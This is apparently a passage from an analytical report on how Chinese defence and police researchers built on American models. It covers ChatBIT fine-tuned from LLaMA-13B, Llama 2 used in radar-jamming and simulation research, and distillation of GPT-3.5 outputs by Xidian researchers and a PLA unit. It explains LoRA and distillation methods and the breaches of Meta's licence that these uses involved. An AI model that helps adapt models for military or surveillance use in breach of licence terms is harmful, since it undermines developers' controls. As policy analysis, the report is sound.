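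Li and Ji recommend following trends in military AI closely, moving data faster and improving the way commanders work with machines. They also want people to check the algorithms' conclusions, because a fast system can spread mistakes quickly. In November, PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) called the study of how AI strengthens armed forces a key to gaining an advantage in combat. The PLA can do much of this by reading about the Americans, as Gao and colleagues did, but it has to supply the data and trained staff itself.

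## Building on Meta's open model: ChatBIT

In June 2024 Zhang, Li and colleagues published *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* in a Chinese defence journal. The paper describes how they made ChatBIT, a language model for military intelligence work, from LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta had released the year before. Because they had the model itself, they did not need to collect answers from an American model.

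Three of the six authors work at Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, and ChatBIT presumably takes its name from the institute's initials. Wei Shunping is at Minzu University of China, a civilian university in Beijing. The other two are at the Academy of Military Sciences, Geng Guotong in its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei in its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. Beijing's municipal science fund paid for the work, and the journal belongs to the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. This is one of the clearer cases of Chinese defence institutions using an American model, because the paper names the model, states a military use and has authors from the PLA's leading research body.

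The paper is about open-source intelligence, which is gathered from public material such as news reports, research papers and social media. Language models could help analysts sort and summarise this material, since there is far more of it than anyone can read, but Zhang and colleagues write that the models then in use hallucinated too badly for military work. ChatBIT looks like an attempt to supply the specialised model that researchers at the Academy's information research centre had found to be missing a few months earlier.

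### How the team trained it

LLaMA-13B is a base model, so it continues whatever text it receives and may well respond to a question with more questions. Zhang and colleagues collected about 100,000 military dialogue records online and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them so that it would answer questions on military subjects.

The team used material from the internet, so it did not have to get secret documents released and labelled. This also meant that ChatBIT could learn little from the records beyond what a patient analyst could have found online.

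Meta had already done most of the computing behind ChatBIT. The best guide to Meta's share is Vicuna, a chatbot that a group of mostly American universities built from the same LLaMA-13B model in March 2023. The group's announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), reports that Meta's original training run took 135,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). Fine-tuning Vicuna on 70,000 conversations took eight processors one day, or 192 GPU-hours, and cost about $300. ChatBIT's dataset was a similar size, so its fine-tuning probably cost about the same.

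Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) further reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) cites the ChatBIT paper when describing LoRA, so the ChatBIT team probably used it.

A language model stores most of its parameters in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in a matrix $W_0$. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

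$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The developer chooses $r$, which is called the rank. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. Training then adjusts only $A$ and $B$.

In LLaMA-13B, many of the matrices have 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or 26.2 million numbers each. With a rank of 8, a common choice, $A$ and $B$ together have 81,920 numbers, or 0.3 percent as many. Developers often adapt two matrices in each of the model's 40 layers, which gives about 6.6 million trainable parameters, or one for every 2,000 of the model's 13 billion.

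LoRA mainly saves memory. Ordinary fine-tuning has to store several extra numbers for every parameter it adjusts, so a model of this size usually needs more than 200 gigabytes and therefore several expensive processors. With LoRA, the frozen model takes about 26 gigabytes and the add-on takes very little, so a single data-centre processor can be enough.

A rank of 8 allows training to change each matrix in only eight independent directions. That is usually enough to change the style and format of a model's answers, but it is less suitable for teaching the model many new facts. This is a limitation for a model meant to stop inventing facts about foreign armies.

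### What the test scores show

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B on questions of military knowledge. They used four standard measures, all of which count the words a model's answer shares with a reference answer.

| Measure | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Runs of up to four words that also occur in the reference | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | Shared single words | 3.21 |
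| ROUGE-2 | Shared pairs of neighbouring words | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words in the same order, with gaps allowed | 1.59 |

Researchers developed these measures for translations and summaries, where a good text tends to resemble the reference. They work less well for questions of fact. If the reference answer is "The laboratory is in Adelphi, Maryland", a model that wrongly answers "The laboratory is in Austin, Texas" shares four of the six words and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 67 out of 100. A model that answers "Its headquarters are at Adelphi, Maryland" is right but shares only two words and gets 33.

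The scores show that ChatBIT's wording was somewhat closer to the reference answers than Vicuna's. This is some evidence of accuracy, because over many questions, answers with more of the right words often contain more of the right facts. But the scores cannot establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that ChatBIT is also more accurate and reliable. To find out whether it hallucinates less, one would have to check each of its statements and count the false ones.

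Vicuna was also an easy model to beat. Its developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations about all kinds of subjects that users had shared online, while ChatBIT was trained on military dialogues. If the test questions resembled those dialogues, ChatBIT would have scored higher just by matching their phrasing. Vicuna was more than a year old by then, too. A comparison with a Chinese model from the same period would have been more informative, since an analyst in Beijing could have used one instead of ChatBIT.

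Cheung describes two of the answers. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. When asked about two Chinese measures of a weapon's contribution to combat, ChatBIT gave a detailed analysis and Vicuna gave a superficial one. These examples are more relevant to accuracy than the word counts, but there are only two, and the model's makers picked them.

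### The claim that ChatBIT reached 90 percent of GPT-4

Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported that ChatBIT performs at about 90 percent of GPT-4's level. That figure is for a different model, Vicuna, and is not a comparison with GPT-4.

LMSYS had asked Vicuna and several other chatbots 80 questions and used GPT-4, which was not one of the chatbots tested, to mark the answers out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers about coding and mathematics.

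The mistake seems to have grown as others repeated it. Cheung wrote that Vicuna had allegedly reached roughly 90 percent of GPT-4's performance. Reuters, in a story of 1 November 2024 that Pakistan Today carried, wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT only with Vicuna, and its lead of two or three points in shared words does not show how close it was to GPT-4. Yet a reader of the Reuters story could easily conclude that ChatBIT was at least 90 percent as capable as GPT-4.

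Sources also disagree about the base model. An early version of the Reuters story, published in The Japan Times, named Llama 2, and Cheung also connects ChatBIT with Llama 2. The paper itself gives "LLaMA-13B", the name of a first-generation model from February 2023. The difference matters because Meta released the two generations under different licence terms.

### Radar jamming and simulated soldiers

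Cheung found two studies from state arms companies that do use Llama 2. In the first, researchers including staff of the aircraft maker AVIC worked on self-defence jamming, in which an aircraft sends radio signals to confuse the radar tracking it. They combined Llama 2 with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a higher numerical reward. Llama 2 chose the general jamming settings, and the reinforcement-learning programs reacted to the opponent's manoeuvres from moment to moment.

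In a simulation, the combination raised the reward by about 25 to 31 percent, and the programs wasted fewer actions. This is the most concrete benefit reported from a Llama model in Chinese weapons research. But the researchers design the reward themselves, and a 30 percent increase does not mean that 30 percent more aircraft would survive. The simulated radar also behaves only as its programmers expect, and a real opponent would try to be less predictable.

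The study's title refers to optimising the *training* of jamming strategies, so Llama may be used only before takeoff, with just the small programs carried on the aircraft. If so, the usual objections to language models in combat, that they are slow and unpredictable, would matter less.

The second study, from an institute of the tank and artillery maker NORINCO, deals with computer-generated forces, the simulated soldiers and vehicles in a computer exercise. These usually follow fixed scripts, so trainees soon learn to predict them. The NORINCO researchers wanted a language model to write more varied scripts and let the simulated forces adapt to terrain, threats and enemy movements. A diagram in their paper shows a training loop for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Cheung describes what such a system could do for PLA training but reports no measured improvement.

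Chinese police researchers have also proposed using Llama to summarise incidents, classify reports, and search social media posts and surveillance transcripts. Cheung mentions Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, as one place where such methods were being studied.

There is no evidence that any of these systems entered service. The jamming study was a simulation, and the NORINCO work was about simulations. ChatBIT was a working model, but Reuters could not confirm its abilities, and its makers did not say whether it was in use. They wrote that after refining it further they would explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Haver judges that the PLA has likely bought generative AI for intelligence purposes, which makes it plausible that a similar system is in use but is not evidence that ChatBIT is.

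### Meta's licence and reply

Meta restricted access to the first LLaMA. The American law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) quotes Meta's announcement that it would grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories. The weights leaked onto the internet about a week after the release. The ChatBIT team could have applied through a university or used a leaked copy.

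Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* allows only non-commercial research. It separately forbids using or modifying the model for "military purposes" or for surveillance, including research on surveillance. Building a model for military intelligence seems to be a clear breach, even if its makers are academics who earn nothing from it. The two arms-company studies come under Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which bans military, warfare and espionage uses.

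Meta did not dispute this. Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". But the company could do very little to enforce that policy, and Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". The licence ends automatically when a user breaks it, but the downloaded files keep working. Meta could sue in San Mateo County, California, where the licence sends disputes, but the courts there have no practical way to make the Academy of Military Sciences delete a file.

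The bans did affect law-abiding users. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* argues that the restrictions disqualify Llama as open-source software, because users of such software must be free to decide how to use it. American defence companies also had reason to be careful, until Meta made an exception for them and for American security agencies on 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story.

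### Did an old 13-billion-parameter model matter?

A Meta spokesperson also said that the alleged role of a "single, and outdated" American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. It was fair to call the model outdated, since Meta had already released Llama 3 by the time the ChatBIT paper appeared. But the same Reuters story also described AVIC's work with Llama 2, so it was not the only American model involved.

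Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, made a more technical objection. She called 100,000 dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and questioned what new capabilities the team had achieved. Her comparison is incomplete because ChatBIT was built on LLaMA-13B, which Meta had already trained on about a trillion tokens, and Vicuna became a popular chatbot with fewer examples than ChatBIT had. Her doubt is still reasonable, because a dataset this small can teach a model to talk like a military analyst without teaching it much of what an analyst needs to know.

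LLaMA-13B probably saved the ChatBIT team some months and some money, but it does not seem to have given the PLA anything it could not have had anyway. At the price LMSYS paid for processors, the 135,000 GPU-hours needed to train LLaMA-13B would cost about $210,000. Failed experiments, data and skilled staff would multiply that figure, but the total would still be small for a national military. The PLA also had the option of using a Chinese model, because Chinese companies were already giving away models of similar size. The Aiwu team, for example, tried a small LLaMA and preferred a Chinese model.

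This reasoning does not extend to every open-weight model. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and said it rivalled the best closed models. Training the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, took about 31 million GPU-hours on newer chips, over 200 times as many as LLaMA-13B took. Few Chinese companies could have trained such a model under American export controls. The largest Llama model in the military studies that Cheung describes is Llama 2-70B, perhaps because papers appear long after the work is done, or because few military laboratories have the hardware to run anything bigger.

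Commentators disagreed about how to respond to ChatBIT. Cheung wants stronger oversight of open releases. Alec Muffett thought the story hardly worth reporting. In a short post on his website, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, he wrote that "all code is dual use" and joked that Reuters would next discover that China uses Linux. The comparison with Linux works for LLaMA-13B, which was cheap to replace, but less well for a model that costs tens of millions of dollars to train and that only a few companies can make.

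William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought that the United States could not keep China out of the "cookie jar" because the two countries' best scientists work together so much. That is a good argument about ideas, which spread through people and papers, but a company can decide not to publish a model's weights. The Pentagon took no side. A spokesman said that open models had benefits and drawbacks and that the department would keep watching what competitors could do.

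### Open-weight models since 2024

American companies kept releasing open-weight models, and Meta's 2025 *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still bans military use. Many Chinese laboratories had started by building on Llama (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025), but Chinese developers soon had less reason to want American models. By December 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the highest-ranked American open model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers, and 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above it.

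Other developers also moved from Llama to Chinese models. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and 63 percent of the new adapted models there that month were based on Chinese ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* puts Qwen's share of new adaptations at 1 percent in January 2024 and 69 percent in February 2026. These figures cover developers worldwide and do not measure military use, though the PLA also turned to Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's.

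A later study from the aircraft industry shows the change. Zou, Ding and colleagues, some of whom work at AVIC's aircraft design institute in Chengdu, wrote *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*. They describe a simulated battlefield to a language model in words and turn its replies into orders for a swarm. They name GPT and DeepSeek, and their method relies on carefully written prompts and does not use Llama.

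Chinese military laboratories would therefore lose little if Meta stopped publishing weights today. The American models they cannot download are more useful to them, although only those models' answers are available, not their weights. By the end of 2024, Chinese civilian researchers had already used such answers to train an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, and had another OpenAI model translate them. The team used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model more than five times the size of LLaMA-13B. It also warned that too much distillation, or training on another model's answers, could leave Chinese developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

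## Copying GPT-3.5's reasoning into small models: the Xidian study

*Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models Based on Chain of Thought* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers in Xi'an bought worked answers from an OpenAI model and trained very small models to imitate them. The work was similar to the Shanghai team's, but came several months earlier and was on a much smaller scale. Four of the five authors were at Xidian University. The fifth, Shen Jianan, whose name is also on the Aiwu paper, was at a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. Shen and two of the others were master's students.

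The teacher was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 designed to complete text rather than chat. Li and colleagues also call it InstructGPT. It was not a frontier model, since GPT-4 had been out for a year. They chose it because they wanted to compare their results with an earlier study, and OpenAI had withdrawn every other model of this type.

The student models were also American. T5 and Flan-T5 came from Google, and GPT-2 came from OpenAI. They have between 60 million and 355 million parameters, so the largest is less than one-thirtieth the size of LLaMA-13B, the base of ChatBIT.

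### How the procedure works

Language models usually solve more problems if they write out the steps first. Telling a very large model to think step by step can be enough to get this improvement, but it does little for small models. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) tested this instruction in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* on AddSub, a set of school word problems about addition and subtraction. A GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters solved 79 percent of the problems, and one with 6.7 billion solved 2.5 percent.

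Ho and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, therefore had the large model write out the steps and trained small models on them. Li and colleagues kept this method but changed how they obtained the teacher model's solutions.

One AddSub question is about marbles. Jason has 43 blue ones and 16 red ones, Tom has 24 blue ones, and the model has to work out how many blue marbles they have together. If this were one of the training questions, the procedure would go like this:

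1. **Generate reasoning for every question.** The teacher receives the marble question with an instruction to think step by step. It might write that the red marbles don't count, that 43 plus 24 is 67, and that the answer is 67. It does the same for the other 275 training questions in AddSub.
2. **Group similar questions.** A program turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists, and sorts them into groups. The marble question would probably join others about adding up two people's belongings.
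3. **Pick an example from each group.** The program starts with the most typical question in the group and takes the first one that the teacher answered correctly. If the teacher had counted the red marbles and answered 83, the program would skip the question and try the next.
4. **Prompt the teacher again.** The teacher receives every question a second time, now with the chosen examples in front of it, and writes a new solution in the same style.
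5. **Extract the answer.** The new solution usually contains the final answer. If it doesn't, the program sends another request.
6. **Train the student.** Training makes the student more likely to write the teacher's solution when it receives the marble question.

The grouping step comes from Auto-CoT, a method that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Amazon introduced in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022). They found that a model tends to repeat the mistakes in its examples if the examples resemble the question. One test question asked how long a chef needed to cook his remaining potatoes. The examples, also about chefs, wrongly gave the time for all the potatoes, so the model made the same mistake. Taking one example from each group makes the model less likely to repeat mistakes in this way.

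Li and colleagues follow the Auto-CoT algorithm almost line by line, though they cite it only in their survey of earlier work. They add the check for correct answers, which is possible because the datasets, unlike a military planning task, come with an answer key.

The procedure is very cheap. OpenAI charged $1.50 per million tokens sent and $2.00 per million received. The study's eight datasets have 3,235 training questions in total, and in one version of the experiment the teacher generated eight solutions to each. If every request contained 1,000 tokens and every reply 100, generating all the solutions would have cost about $44. Ho and colleagues spent $1,981 on their experiments, mostly when OpenAI was charging $20 per million tokens.

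Li and colleagues write that extracting the answer from the first reply halved their costs. But the examples they include in each request make it much longer. Ho and colleagues estimated that a request with eight examples costs about eight times as much as one with none.

Ho and colleagues also warned that bad actors could use their method to deploy reasoning at scale. They hoped model providers would learn to recognise the pattern of requests, but this would be hard if the requests were only a few dollars' worth of school arithmetic problems.

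### Results for the teacher and the students

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the eight public datasets. The old method comes from Ho and colleagues, and the new one from Li and colleagues. The student figures are for T5 after training on one new solution per question.

| Dataset | Task | Teacher, old method | Teacher, new method | T5, 60 million | T5, 220 million | Guessing |
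|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | Arithmetic | 81.5 | 91.3 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 0 |
| AddSub | Arithmetic | 76.7 | 91.1 | 7.6 | 10.1 | 0 |
| MultiArith | Arithmetic in several steps | 78.8 | 98.1 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 0 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic with varied wording | 64.2 | 79.3 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Date Understanding | Working out a date | 67.6 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 17.1 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | Following swaps | 53.2 | 63.0 | 52.0 | 59.6 | 33.3 |
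| Last Letter Concatenation | Joining the last letters of names | 57.7 | 82.0 | 44.7 | 60.0 | 0 |
| Coin Flip | Is the coin still heads up? | 90.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The rise on AddSub from 76.7 to 91.1 percent is a result for OpenAI's model. It shows that the training material got better, and nothing about what the students learned from it. The two students answered 9 and 12 of the 119 test questions correctly. With the old method they had managed 6 and 9, so all the extra work gained each of them three questions. (The captions on the separate tables for AddSub and Date Understanding appear to be swapped, but the text and the overall results settle which is which.)

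The teacher model's improvement also has more than one cause. The figures for the old method are identical to those Ho and colleagues published for an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, so the comparison changes both the method and the model. Better examples probably explain much of the improvement, since Auto-CoT had already raised text-davinci-002's score on AddSub from 74.7 to 84.8 percent.

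Li and colleagues leave out a more important comparison. Ho and colleagues had also trained T5 on the correct answers alone, without any reasoning from OpenAI's models. Those T5 models scored 8.4 and 11.8 percent on AddSub, slightly more than the Xidian models, and did as well or better on the other three arithmetic sets. The two teams may have trained their models differently, so small differences mean little. Still, these results show hardly any sign that GPT-3.5's reasoning helped T5 with arithmetic.

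Training on eight solutions per question helped a little. The T5 students scored 10.1 and 13.4 percent on AddSub, two questions better than when trained on answers alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gain was smaller than the extra data should have produced, because the teacher's eight solutions were too similar. The best arithmetic score of any student in the study was 19.4 percent, from a Flan-T5 model on MultiArith.

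Ho and colleagues found that most of their student models' errors on AddSub were in arithmetic rather than reasoning. One model's answer to the marble question had the form of a correct solution, leaving out the red marbles and adding 43 and 24, but it gave the total as 77 instead of 67.

The students did far better on simple tasks that needed little calculation. Both T5 models got every Coin Flip question right and matched the teacher on dates. But T5 had also scored 100 percent on Coin Flip and about 80 percent on dates when trained on answers alone. The reasoning helped most clearly with joining letters, where training on answers alone had led to scores of only 24.7 and 44.0 percent.

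Some of this success may be pattern matching, because many questions in these datasets differ only in their names and numbers. When Ho and colleagues split the questions so that no pattern appeared in both the training and test sets, their largest student's MultiArith score fell from 34.4 to 21.4 percent. Li and colleagues split the questions at random, so their students could benefit from such patterns. They conclude that even small models can acquire excellent logical reasoning, but their arithmetic scores contradict this.

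### What the authors wanted

Li and colleagues credit Google with the idea of the chain of thought, and researchers in the United States, Britain and Japan with extending it. They write that Chinese work on it started later, mainly in the second half of 2022. By their account, Chinese researchers mostly borrow from foreign results and try to reproduce them on Chinese data, and they lack agreed standards, suitable datasets and theory.

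The Xidian study is good evidence for the first half of Reuters's conclusion, that Chinese defence institutions see American models as a source of technical insight. But the insight also came from published papers, and not all of those were American. Ho and colleagues worked in South Korea, and the Auto-CoT paper's first author was at a Chinese university.

There is less evidence that the authors wanted to close a gap with American rivals. They say they want smaller models because those with tens of billions of parameters are expensive to run and harder to put to practical use. They name no military or police application, and their datasets are general puzzles. They also suggest passing harder reasoning from the small model to the large one, which an isolated military network could not do if the large model were on OpenAI's servers.

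The only military element visible in the paper is Shen's affiliation, but a military motive is still possible. Aiwu relies on small specialised models, so a laboratory that builds such systems would want to know how to train them cheaply, and a trial on public puzzles would be a sensible first step.

Cheung overstates the study's success. He writes that the team "greatly improve" model performance, but in the paper that phrase describes the data from the teacher model. He also writes that the researchers corrected weaker outputs by hand, but the "heuristic correction" that Li and colleagues describe is an automatic check that skips examples with wrong answers rather than rewriting them. If anything, this makes the method easier to scale up, because correcting outputs by hand would need staff.

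Cheung also points to OpenAI's current terms of use. A model that gets nine out of ten simple sums wrong hardly competes with OpenAI's products, so the ban on building competing models is hard to apply here. The restriction on national-security uses would apply only if the team had an unstated purpose of that kind.

### Is reasoning the prize?

Cheung sees the study as part of a larger pattern. He calls frontier reasoning "the prize" because it is the most expensive ability to build and the one where American laboratories have the clearest lead. A developer who collects a model's chains of thought can benefit from that investment without repeating it, and Cheung sees a premeditated Chinese effort to do so.

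The Xidian study supports his view of what the researchers wanted. Li and colleagues sought GPT-3.5's reasoning as well as its answers, and they designed most of their procedure to get more and better reasoning from it. A team at Guizhou Minzu University published a similar study in 2026, also using GPT-3.5 as the teacher, in which they kept only answers that agreed with one another.

However, the study does not show a valuable gain in capability. GPT-3.5, the teacher model, was already out of date, and the small models trained on its reasoning could not solve school arithmetic problems. A laboratory that wanted the best American reasoning in 2024 would have started with GPT-4, and Li and colleagues suggest using a better teacher in future work.

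Cheung's estimate of one to two years between experiment and publication does not fit this case. The journal received the manuscript from Li and colleagues on 2 April 2024 and put it online on 25 May, less than eight weeks later. The paper probably reflects fairly well what this team could do in early 2024. Richer or more secretive groups may have been well ahead, but this paper is not evidence of that.

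### Distilling reasoning into larger students

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published much stronger evidence that reasoning can be distilled. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presented a model that writes long chains of thought. DeepSeek used R1 to generate 800,000 samples, then trained Chinese Qwen models and American Llama models on them. The table shows some of the results on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

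| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | Not public | 9.3 | 49.9 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 |

Even the smallest student model beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics, a much harder test than AddSub. It did worse than GPT-4o on science questions and on one programming test, but better on another programming test. This suggests that a very small model can learn how to work through mathematics problems, but has less room for the knowledge that other subjects need.

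The Xidian team's poor results therefore don't mean that distilling reasoning fails in general. DeepSeek's smallest student has about seven times as many parameters as the larger T5. It learned from 800,000 samples, while the Xidian students had at most eight solutions to each of 276 questions for AddSub. DeepSeek also started from newer models that had already learned far more from ordinary text. These two studies don't show which difference mattered most.

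Guo and colleagues also compared distillation with reinforcement learning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0 percent on AIME. The distilled student of the same size scored 72.6 percent. They conclude that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

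Cheung cites this paper as a reason to expect that the distillation of Western models will continue. The paper is good evidence that distillation works, but the teacher model was Chinese. DeepSeek had also developed much of R1's reasoning without a teacher. R1-Zero, an early version, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME through reinforcement learning. It had no worked solutions to imitate, and its reward depended mainly on the final answer. So a Chinese company could build strong reasoning without collecting chains of thought from an American model.

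Some American influence remains. R1 is built on an earlier DeepSeek model that learned from web pages, and Guo and colleagues found that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They admit that the earlier model may have gained knowledge from OpenAI's models indirectly, but write that they did not deliberately add such answers in the last phase of its training.

By late 2026, distilling long reasoning from strong models such as R1 had become the main way to pass reasoning on to small ones, according to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026). But when Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase trained Qwen students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on worked solutions to mathematics problems, the students became worse at mathematics in most cases (*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, 2026). Recent models are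 already good at mathematics, and the extra training may make them forget some of what they know, though the cause is still uncertain.

Kajitsuka and colleagues got better results on tasks that the students could not yet do. They chose 15 tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 percentage points. Distillation consistently helped on 11 of them with one pair of teachers and on 10 with another. When one teacher was much better than the other, its students usually did as well as the other's or better. This was mainly because the better teacher solved more questions and so supplied more correct examples. The quality of its reasoning mattered less.

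This may help explain why the Xidian student models improved so little. Raising the teacher's accuracy from 76.7 to 91.1 percent yields only about a fifth more correct solutions.

Distilled student models may also copy a teacher model's long and unnecessary reasoning, as *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes. On one set of competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's answers averaged 711. Reasoning of that length would be a serious drawback on a drone, which has little computing power and may have to react within seconds.

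DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, so a Chinese military laboratory with enough hardware can run a strong reasoning model as a teacher on its own computers. The laboratory can read the model's whole chain of thought, and no American company sees the questions. An American teacher would be worth the extra trouble mainly on tasks where it is much better than the Chinese alternatives.

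## Copying GPT-3.5's code summaries: the paper from PLA Unit 96941

The case news reports cite most often is a seven-page paper from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes using output from GPT-3.5 to train a small model that explains computer code. According to Reuters, the unit wanted a model of its own because it could not send its code to an outside company. Cheung also presents the paper as a case of PLA researchers distilling an OpenAI model.

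Two researchers at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, Su and McMillan (2023), had already done the same thing in *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*. They had GPT-3.5 describe 2.15 million pieces of code, trained a small model on the descriptions and put all of it online. The abstract of the Chinese paper follows theirs almost sentence by sentence. The unit may therefore have reused the American data without sending OpenAI a question.

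It is also unclear what kind of unit this is. The journal prints only its number and a Beijing postcode. Reuters calls it an intelligence and cyber unit, while Cheung writes that it may be part of the Rocket Force because its number begins with 96. Both could be right, since a missile force needs its own intelligence and software staff.

### Two nearly identical abstracts

The English abstract of the Chinese paper has six sentences, each with a counterpart in the Notre Dame abstract, in the same order.

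| Su and McMillan | You and colleagues |
|---|---|
| "Summaries are usually only a single sentence long" | "Summaries are usually only one sentence long" |
| "programmers must send their code to untrusted third parties" | "programmers must send their code to an untrusted third party" |
| "in a process related to knowledge distillation" | "through a process related to knowledge distillation" |

Both abstracts end with a 350-million-parameter student model that is about as good as GPT-3.5 at this one task. The Chinese version leaves out an example summary and the detail that the model runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The small differences in wording are what one would expect if one person had translated the American abstract into Chinese and another had translated it back.

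The overlap seems to go beyond the abstract. Cheung quotes a sentence from the body of the Chinese paper that reports no significant differences between the two models' summaries "in terms of accuracy, completeness, or concision". Su and McMillan had reported the same result for the same three qualities, in the same order. Cheung does not mention their study.

None of this proves misconduct. The abstract does not credit Su and McMillan, but authors seldom cite anyone in an abstract, and the paper itself may credit them.

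### How the Notre Dame experiment worked

A code summary tells programmers what a piece of code does, so they don't have to work it out line by line. One of Su and McMillan's examples is "changes all visible polygons to the color blue". Summaries are especially useful for old software whose authors have left.

Su and McMillan worked with Java, a common programming language in which programmers divide their code into named blocks called methods. The US National Science Foundation paid for part of the research. The procedure went like this:

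1. They collected GPT-3.5's summaries of 2.15 million Java methods.
2. As the student they took jam, a small model that Su and other colleagues had released earlier. It has the same design as GPT-2 and had already learned from 52 million Java methods.
3. They joined each method to its summary, with the code first, to make one training example.
4. They trained jam to predict these examples piece by piece. Nearly every summary starts with a verb such as "gets" or "prints", so jam learned to pick a verb that fits the code and to continue from there.
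5. They tested it on methods that they had kept out of jam's earlier training.

This is distillation from text alone, as in the Xidian study.

Many Java methods already come with a comment by the programmer, so Su and McMillan also checked whether GPT-3.5 was worth copying. Human judges preferred GPT-3.5's summaries to these comments and found the summaries more accurate and complete, though not more concise. Programmers' comments tend to be short and leave out details that a newcomer needs.

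Su and McMillan also trained models on 170,000 methods, paired with either the programmers' comments or GPT-3.5's summaries. The judges preferred the summaries from models trained on GPT-3.5's output in 71 percent of cases, and those from models trained on the programmers' comments in 24 percent. Even a military unit with plenty of well-commented code would therefore have had a reason to want GPT-3.5's output.

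### Model size and the amount of data

Su and McMillan trained jam in three sizes. For comparison, they trained StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters already trained on a huge collection of code in many languages. The table shows how closely each student model's summaries matched GPT-3.5's on METEOR, which measures shared words and gives partial credit for similar ones. A perfect match would score 100.

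| GPT-3.5 summaries used in training | jam, 38 million | jam, 110 million | jam, 350 million | StarCoder, 15.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 33.9 | 36.7 | 40.7 | 44.8 |
| 620,000 | 28.3 | 34.0 | 41.6 | 45.6 |
| 1.25 million | 30.2 | 35.6 | 42.6 | 46.4 |
| 2.15 million | 32.1 | 37.2 | 44.8 | Not trained |

The largest jam model, trained on all 2.15 million summaries, did as well as StarCoder trained on 170,000, although StarCoder has 44 times as many parameters. More data can therefore make up for a model's small size, but only up to a point. The smallest jam model did worse with more data, possibly because it was too small to learn more than superficial patterns from so many examples.

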